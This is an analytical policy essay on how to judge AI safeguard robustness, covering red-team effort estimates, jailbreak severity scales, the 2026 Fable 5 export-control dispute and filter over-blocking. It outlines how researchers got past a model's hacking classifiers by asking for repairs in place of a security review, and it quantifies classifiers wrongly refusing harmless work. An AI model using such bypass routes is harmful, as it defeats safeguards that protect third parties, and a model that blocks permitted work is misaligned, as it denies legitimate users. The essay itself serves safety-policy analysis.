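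OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying very capable models until the company has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. A critic who reviewed them in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the directions for preventing misuse were fine, but that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The wording may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August. It had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability and that another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

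European regulators use similarly open language. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to using safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or retraining, given how they release the model. Retraining is mainly a concern for open-weight models. The Code does not give a number for "sufficiently", so each company has to set its own. Signatories must also set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 partly to show how its practices align with the Code, has separate sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

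All these tests refer in some way to the harm that is still possible with safeguards in place, so a company cannot pass just by matching its competitors. But two honest assessors could apply "sufficiently minimize" to the same evidence and disagree, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### Red-teamers and real attackers

Evidence about how much effort circumvention takes comes almost entirely from red teams, so its value depends heavily on how well they represent attackers. Clymer and colleagues try to make red teams stronger than the novices they represent by having the developer hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them more when they succeed, and exclude anyone with shares in the company. If these testers need 50 hours, a lone beginner will usually need longer. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they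 expect attackers to have.

The results of Anthropic's public challenge, which used an earlier set of classifiers for chemical weapons, are hard to interpret. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The average leaves out everyone who gave up, so it understates how long a typical participant would have needed.

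The participants also had help that a criminal would lack, which makes the real attacker's task look too easy. A grader told them how well each answer scored, and on the sixth question the successful ones needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice with a half-correct recipe has no such grader and may discover the mistake only when the experiment fails. However, the strength of the tested classifiers makes the task look too hard. Anthropic planned to use smaller classifiers in its product and to block fewer harmless requests, and it warned that the product might be less robust. Nobody knows whether the feedback or the stronger classifiers had the larger effect.

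Even a perfect measurement of effort would show only how hard it is to discover a jailbreak. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, the next user may need only a few minutes to copy it. In the example safety case, the red team can search for jailbreaks that others have found, so the measured effort drops as soon as the team finds the post. The measurement would miss a jailbreak that circulates privately among a few attackers. Anthropic considers such private sharing unlikely, because each holder could claim a reward by reporting the jailbreak. But the top reward comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work, and someone who intends to use the jailbreak, or can sell it for more, has little reason to claim the reward.

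### Who sets the threshold

For now, each company largely decides how much risk is acceptable. In the example safety case, *T* may come from the developer's own safety framework. A company that has spent years on a model has an interest in finding the remaining risk acceptable, and misuse would mostly harm people who are not the company's customers.

Companies can also change the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite moved away from such promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author defending the change in a personal capacity pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic then issued four more versions by July, revising one of its weapons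 thresholds in the May version.

Under its framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when it appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds the condition that overall risk must not increase.

Both companies have a serious argument for this flexibility. If a cautious developer holds back while a careless one releases an equally capable model, attackers will use the careless one's model and the public gains little. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to keep its own risk low regardless of what others do. But standards can also fall gradually under this reasoning. If every company counts only the harm its model adds to what competitors' models already make possible, each can report a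 small addition while the total becomes very large. Anthropic avoided this in its 2025 report by using a fixed baseline, a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, so competitors' bad safeguards didn't make its own look better.

Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It would be sensible for developers, who know their systems best, to estimate the effort an attack takes, and for a public authority to check those estimates and set the acceptable level of harm. The authority would then have to say openly how many expected deaths a year it would accept in return for a more useful chatbot, which no government has yet done.

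## Standards based on what a jailbreak unlocks

In June 2026 the US government decided to keep an AI model from all foreign nationals because of one jailbreak. Anthropic, which had released the model three days earlier, replied that the jailbreak unlocked nothing an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere. On this view, jailbreaks differ so much in what they unlock that people should grade them by severity, and only a serious one shows that a safeguard is inadequate. Residual risk is hard to calculate because it requires guessing how many attackers there are and how patient they are, but people can grade a jailbreak without those guesses.

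### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers that block hacking requests. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports Anthropic's statement that its own and outside red teams found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing.

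Within days, researchers at Amazon got past the classifiers. According to Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, they gave Fable some code with known vulnerabilities and some in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. Then, by hand and in several steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic about the problem.

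On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison kept sending Fable a test message that evening, and it stopped answering about four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order (Willison, 2026).

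### The government's reasons

Press accounts of Lutnick's letter differ slightly. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in NewsTimes, 2026) says that he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026) says that he did name a risk, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. The accounts can both be right if Lutnick stated the risk without explaining why these models made such use likely.

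David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave a fuller explanation the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that neither the government nor the "trusted partner", presumably Amazon, shared Anthropic's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious. He argued that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, so a jailbreak that let people operate it had to be serious.

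That argument holds only if the jailbreak gave access to what makes Mythos dangerous. To test this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit.

These are the company's own tests, but some independent experts reached a similar view. Moussouris, who runs a security firm and designed the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting software flaws, called the behaviour routine defensive work. She appears to be the only outside expert who read Amazon's report. Anthropic gave it to her, though *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison, reports her saying that the company wasn't paying her. Dozens of security practitioners also signed an open letter saying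 that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

The comparison with weaker models is also limited because a jailbreak may unlock more than its discoverers managed to do with it, a point neither side seems to have raised. Amazon's researchers used flaws that people already knew about or had deliberately planted, and weaker models can find many such flaws. Anthropic can fairly say that the report exposed no Mythos-level ability, but the report doesn't describe trying the technique on code with much harder flaws, where Fable might have outdone the other models.

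The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", presumably the chance of the models reaching the wrong users. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, again citing an evaluation of those risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. It also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable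 and Mythos models* attributes the outcome to the tighter safeguards and Anthropic's offer of expanded early access for the government.

Anthropic repaired a jailbreak that it considered nearly harmless to satisfy officials who considered it dangerous, and the two sides had no agreed standard for judging it. Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards". The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes that there was no jailbreak, yet thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable down. He argues that a government with a good reason must be able to demand this, and that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

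### Anthropic's severity scale

When it brought Fable back, Anthropic distinguished between minor, narrow harmful, and universal jailbreaks. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets answers only to those requests. Anthropic classified every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

In July Anthropic published a more detailed draft, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the idea on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

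A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic defines the first, capability gain, as how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds specialists up, and whose misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if most of the output is wrong and only an expert can pick out the useful parts, because the attacker still needs expertise.

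Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. The third axis, ease of weaponization, measures how much effort and skill with language models someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that takes great skill at prompting may still produce work that would impress a professional hacker, so its scores for ease and capability gain can differ widely.

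The last axis is discoverability. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0. The score can rise suddenly if the secret leaks.

The reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding may seem crude, but it makes sense if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

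log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log availability.

Estimating harm roughly means multiplying the factors. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, for instance, the product is zero however many people know about it. A sum would still give a useless technique points for being widely known, so Anthropic has a special rule that rates any jailbreak with a score of 0 for capability gain CJS-0 without further scoring.

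The rule doesn't help when the gain is small but above zero. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes, while another scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. Both total 7, so they start at the same level, even though the first is only slightly better than existing tools and the second does a specialist's work.

Reviewers can correct some such cases, because the provisional level is a minimum. They may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

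- A single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.
- The jailbreak combines with other known ones to create a much greater risk.

### One flaw, two grades

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, was present in a vast number of programs, and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

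If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been large, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then. If the technique worked on nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth, and the total might understate the danger. But reviewers may raise the level for outputs like Log4Shell.

A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated CJS-0. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be 0, even though the model's output is the same in both cases. SecurityBrief UK explains that a technique counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially cuts the expertise, time or resources an attack takes.

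If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0, even though it is very easy to use. Sacks would presumably dispute the score for capability gain. But he and Amodei would then be arguing about whether other models can do the same thing, which people can test, rather than whether to call the technique "serious".

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework concerns attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, and the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" and suspects, without confirmation, that the company helped develop the new version. The Forum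 is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: specialist-level output with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 3: about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: works on one action or target. 3: works on at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
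| Ease of use | Higher scores for less effort and less prompting skill | 0: an expert has to steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work, or a well-kept secret. Top score: public | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |
| Final grade | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

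The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the other two as likelihood, then adds the two results. It also gives more influence to capability gain, which Tom's Hardware describes as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. If "ceiling" means that a jailbreak with a small gain can't earn a high grade just by being easy and well known, the Forum has dealt with the problem of the two jailbreaks that both total 7.

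The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. The score means that the developer should handle it through its normal policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. For example, criminals can already pay someone to flood a website with traffic until it goes down, so a jailbreak that helps with this gets 0 for capability gain unless the resulting attack is better than the ones on sale.

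The top score for capability gain is harder to interpret. Suppose a jailbreak completely bypasses the safeguards of a mediocre model, and other tools are just as good. The jailbreak could score a 3 because the model now performs as well as it would without safeguards, or a 0 because the jailbreak adds nothing to what those tools already offer. The second reading fits the framework's purpose better, and the Forum could easily specify this in the final version.

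### Developers as their own examiners

A developer often has the best evidence about a jailbreak and the strongest reason to give it a low grade. In the Fable case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and published the results. Allowing grades to be raised but not lowered doesn't prevent lenient grading, because a developer can score capability gain as 0 at the start.

Companies also cite severity when outsiders find a weakness. After FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks of Gemini, Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. The criticism was fair because FAR.AI had not measured how much the answers would help an attacker. But any company could say the same about any jailbreak, so the criticism is much more convincing when the company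 publishes a severity grade and the tests behind it.

Defenders of grading can answer that outsiders can check the most important score. A security firm that knows which vulnerabilities a jailbroken model found can test whether a public scanner or an open-weight model finds them too. But the details are hard to get, because developers have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak. In the Fable case, even the experts who signed the open letter had to rely on one colleague's description.

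A public body could receive the details in confidence and assign the grade. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Those commitments would let CAISI check many of Anthropic's grades, though the company would still decide which jailbreaks count as significant.

Honest reviewers will disagree too. With four axes scored from 0 to 3, two reviewers who differ by one point in the same direction on each axis would be four points apart on a 12-point scale. The Forum's more specific definitions should reduce such differences, but nobody will know by how much until separate teams grade the same jailbreaks.

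### When the baseline moves

Both schemes measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's grade falls as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) identified the choice of baseline as an unsolved problem. The Forum's new framework, a year later, uses a moving baseline, so a jailbreak graded 0 in 2028 may unlock a much more powerful ability than one graded 0 today.

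Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools can make two serious jailbreaks look harmless. Suppose two companies have equally powerful models that are better at hacking than anything else available. If someone finds an easy jailbreak of one model, the capability gain is large. If someone then jailbreaks the other model too, each company can count the other's model as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak as 0. Neither company then has an urgent reason to act, even though repairing both models would take the ability away from attackers.

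Something like this could easily happen, because safeguards vary so much between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If reviewers count what an easily jailbroken rival model can do as already available, the most careless company's model will lower the grades given to jailbreaks of everyone else's. Open-weight models will lower them too. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months.

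In cybersecurity, stopping Fable from finding a flaw that every scanner can find doesn't slow attackers, but it does hinder people trying to repair the flaw. Anthropic argues that letting Fable find and fix a vulnerability is beneficial when many available models can find it. For example, by the time every attacker could look for the Log4Shell vulnerability, every defender could too, and anyone who installed the patch was safe from it.

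The reply works less well for biological weapons. If instructions for making a pathogen leak from one model, a second leak may give attackers little new information, but the first leak does not make anyone immune to the pathogen. The fixed baseline in Anthropic's earlier safeguards report suits that risk better.

Even in cybersecurity, a moving baseline is better for deciding which jailbreak to repair first than for judging whether companies' safeguards are good enough overall. Reviewers could avoid the problem of the two jailbroken models by excluding from the baseline any ability that attackers can get only through another company's unrepaired jailbreak. They would still include open-weight models, since nobody can recall those. They could also publish a second score that uses the baseline from a fixed date, which would show whether attackers' tools were becoming more dangerous even while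 every new jailbreak got a low grade.

### Harms that need no new capability

Capability gain is the wrong measure for a sexual deepfake. Suppose a jailbreak gets an image generator to undress a real person in a photograph. Other apps can already do this, so the capability gain is 0, and Anthropic's rule would rate the jailbreak "informational". The person in the photograph still suffers the full harm, which is of the kind the Amsterdam order against Grok was meant to prevent.

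Neither Anthropic nor the Forum proposes to grade images this way, since both schemes cover only cyberattacks. But their other axes would be useful for images, because they measure factors that affect how many people get hurt. A technique that works on any photograph, needs no skill and is widely shared on social media will have far more victims than one that worked once for an expert.

0DIN, which rates jailbreaks that researchers report, has a scheme without capability gain. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

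score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*),

where *V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* is how fully the output delivers the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three companies in five, seven models in ten and two subjects in three, with an average *F* of 80%, and scores 6.95.

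This formula treats a jailbreak as more serious when it also works on other companies' models, whereas under the Forum's framework this can reduce the capability gain. A jailbreak that worked on one company in five and one model in ten would still score 6.65 if it worked on every subject and delivered everything asked for. Thal (2026) says in *JEF Framework Expansion* that 0DIN also measures how much prohibited copyrighted material a model outputs, another case in which the output itself can be the harm. The formula doesn't account for the number of victims or how easily people can find the technique, so it would need changes before anyone used it for deepfakes.

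### From a grade to a decision

A grade describes one jailbreak, but a judgement about a safeguard has to consider all of its jailbreaks. A model with fifty medium-graded jailbreaks may be more dangerous than a model with one high-graded jailbreak that takes weeks to use. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a grade when jailbreaks reinforce each other, but has no formula for combining grades.

A jailbreak can also score low for breadth and still be a serious problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous, and say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Their example of a limited jailbreak, the Fable case, is a poor one if Anthropic's tests were right. But their general point is sound, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works for their purpose. Anthropic partly accepts this point by letting a single severe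 output raise the grade.

The grade also has to lead to action. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the promise of urgency applies very late. The draft sets no deadlines for the lower levels and doesn't say at what level a developer should withdraw a model.

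Governments would need their own rule for suspending a model. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) told Lutnick that his order appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few days while an independent team grades the jailbreak, and require them to lift the order if the grade is low. Under such a law, Anthropic's customers would have lost Fable for less than the eighteen days the controls lasted, and the government would have had to say what it thought the jailbreak unlocked.

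## The limit set by wrongly blocked requests

The classifier that helped get Fable 5 back on the market flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did, but it would still rate as an improvement under a standard that measures only resistance to jailbreaks. Many security professionals think a filter can be too strict, and the EU's highest court has ruled against filters for that reason. If they are right, a robustness standard needs to set a limit on wrongly blocked requests as well as a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks.

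### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests it blocks, then

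share of blocks that are correct = *ht* / (*ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Here *h* is only one in 10,000, so a better catch rate hardly reduces the share of blocks that are wrong. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 harmful requests, 98% of its blocks would still be wrong. For half its blocks to be right, it could block only about one in 10,000 harmless requests. Raising the threshold would achieve this, but the filter would miss more harmful requests. The catch rates and error rates below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

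| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 990 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Lenient | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Moving from lenient to moderate wrongly blocks 15 harmless requests for each extra harmful request caught. The next step wrongly blocks 300, and the last one 3,750. The ratio rises because the most obviously harmful requests have the highest scores, and each lower threshold blocks more requests in the score range where most are harmless. A provider might reasonably accept 3,750 wrongful blocks to stop one more request for help with a nerve agent, but not to stop one more insult.

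The harm from a wrongful block depends on what happens next, so a low share of correct blocks doesn't by itself make a filter unacceptable. If blocked users get an answer from a slightly weaker model, a filter may be tolerable even when 98% of its blocks are wrong, but the same error rate would be outrageous if the provider closed their accounts or called the police.

### Refusals and computing costs at Anthropic

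Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours testing a prototype filter built by Sharma and colleagues. It resisted universal jailbreaks well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical filter against chemical weapons content, which blocked 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

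The team set the thresholds for this second filter to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping wrongful blocking under fixed limits. On WildChat, the filter could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate in longer conversations and wrongly block at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it could add at most five percentage points to the refusal rate. So the company already limits over-blocking in practice, but it chooses the limits itself.

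An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of wrongful blocks for a small group of users. The filter blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. It wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for AI models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A research chemist whose questions resemble GPQA's would have about one in four blocked, while most other customers would never notice the filter. A ceiling on wrongful blocks should therefore apply separately to each field that the filter affects. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the mistakes occur partly because the classifier is weak at chemistry.

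The filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested a year later were cheaper and refused less.

| System | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on prompt and answer | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8 |
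| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

If the older system added roughly the 23.7% measured in 2025, the final one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so computing cost is a weak excuse for a large provider not to have such a filter.

Most of the fall in wrongly blocked requests seems to have come from changes other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses more traffic than the two-stage one, about 5,000 requests in 10 million compared with 3,600. It appeared to resist attacks better, with red-teamers finding one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts compared with five in 569,000 on the two-stage system, but those counts are too small to show which system is harder to beat.

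### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, so they let through only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users with harmless requests.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
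- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems. Anthropic expects to block these too until it can better limit access to trustworthy people.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of the margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches. Any block here is probably a mistake.

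A classifier often cannot tell from the text whether a request is legitimate. A penetration tester and a burglar may ask for the same thing, but only the tester has the owner's permission.

TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reports that security researchers complained about the filters soon after the launch. The complaints continued after the model came back with its new classifier. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, words such as "security" or "unsafe" in a project's files could get a request blocked or sent to an older model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. CyberScoop quotes her as saying that defenders ask an AI to fix a bug, explain the fix and write a test for it, and that this is the most valuable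 thing a model can do for them.

Moussouris makes a strong case that the margin most hurts the people who repair software. She also argues that models with such limits are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, but that depends on how much the filter hinders attackers, which can't be judged from defenders' complaints.

These are anecdotes, and outsiders have little data to check them against. Tech Jack Solutions passes on Anthropic's unverified figure that the classifiers sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This looks a hundred times worse than the 0.05% in the table above, but the two numbers measure different things. If a filter blocks one request in 2,000 at random, the chance that it interrupts a session of 100 requests is

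1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 4.9%.

A programmer working with an AI agent can easily make 100 requests in a session, so a rate of wrongly blocked requests that looks negligible per request can be a regular nuisance. A ceiling on wrongful blocks therefore has to specify its unit, such as requests or sessions.

The margin was even wider in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It defends the choice by arguing that Fable could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and that refining the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

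In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, spelled out more harmless uses and retrained it. Biology requests then triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the earlier blocks protected nobody, though the stricter classifier did allow an earlier launch. But the announcement gives no measure of resistance to jailbreaks before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier is easier to jailbreak. Fable still refuses to help with virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

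Anthropic estimates that the cybersecurity filters in Fable 5.1, released in September, also interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session, according to Logan Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell.

Anthropic also launched Fable with hidden safeguards for one further class of requests. According to a company statement that Willison quotes, visible safeguards have to be robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Within days Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguards visible. A ceiling on wrongful blocking would, by itself, encourage hidden filters of this kind, and users can't contest a block they don't know about.

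The floor on jailbreak resistance and the ceiling on wrongly blocked requests also have to apply to the same version of the filter. Otherwise a company could publish the jailbreak resistance of a version that refuses 44% of traffic alongside the refusal rate of a different version. Providers can also change the settings after a test. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that any score for Fable with its classifiers on can go out of date, because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

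### Letting verified users through

A filter can't determine from a request who sent it, so Anthropic has programmes that relax the rules for verified security workers and life scientists. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company widened access for security teams in October, after its defensive project, Glasswing, had verified at least 129,000 software flaws.

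Verification works by changing the base rate of harmful requests. These should be rarer among approved penetration testers than among anonymous users asking the same questions, so blocking a tester's request is even more likely to be a mistake, and a more lenient threshold makes sense. The provider can then be strict with everyone else and wrongly block fewer requests than if it were strict with all users.

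But applying for an exemption takes time and means giving up some privacy. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own project. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity card or passport, and give up any arrangement limiting how long Anthropic keeps their data. Anthropic might still have said no. The complaint is fair, since someone protecting customers' data may be unable to accept a condition that exposes it to another company.

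Verification also helps only the people who pass it. Suppose half of the 50,000 wrongful blocks in the first example fall on security workers and biologists, and a fifth of that half fall on approved users. Verification then prevents 5,000 blocks and leaves 45,000. Moussouris expects that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Students, hobbyists and small firms without a security department are likely to have the most trouble proving that they are professionals.

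An identity check doesn't establish that a request is harmless. An approved tester can attack a server that belongs to someone else, and anyone who steals an approved account gets its privileges. Providers therefore still have to monitor approved accounts, which further reduces those users' privacy.

### The European cases on filtering

The CJEU considered over-blocking before it decided the kino.to case. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing music without permission. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make this impossible. To comply, Scarlet would have had to examine all its customers' traffic, find the shared files, work out which ones infringed copyright, and block those.

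In *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), the CJEU held that EU law forbids such an order. The order amounted to general monitoring, which the EU's e-commerce directive bars states from imposing on internet providers. It would also have forced Scarlet to run a complicated and costly system permanently at its own expense, and it would have intruded on customers' personal data.

The Court added that the filter might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and so might block lawful communications. Whether someone may share a song can depend on copyright exceptions that differ between countries, on whether the song is still in copyright, and on whether its author has given it away. Recognising the song with software doesn't establish any of these facts. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court reached the same conclusion about a social network that stored its users' files.

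Ten years later, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022), the Court upheld a filtering duty. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. Poland asked the Court to strike down this rule, arguing that it forced platforms to filter uploads in advance and so violated freedom of expression. The Court agreed that many platforms would have to use automatic filters and that this restricts free expression, but it found that the directive protects lawful uploads well enough.

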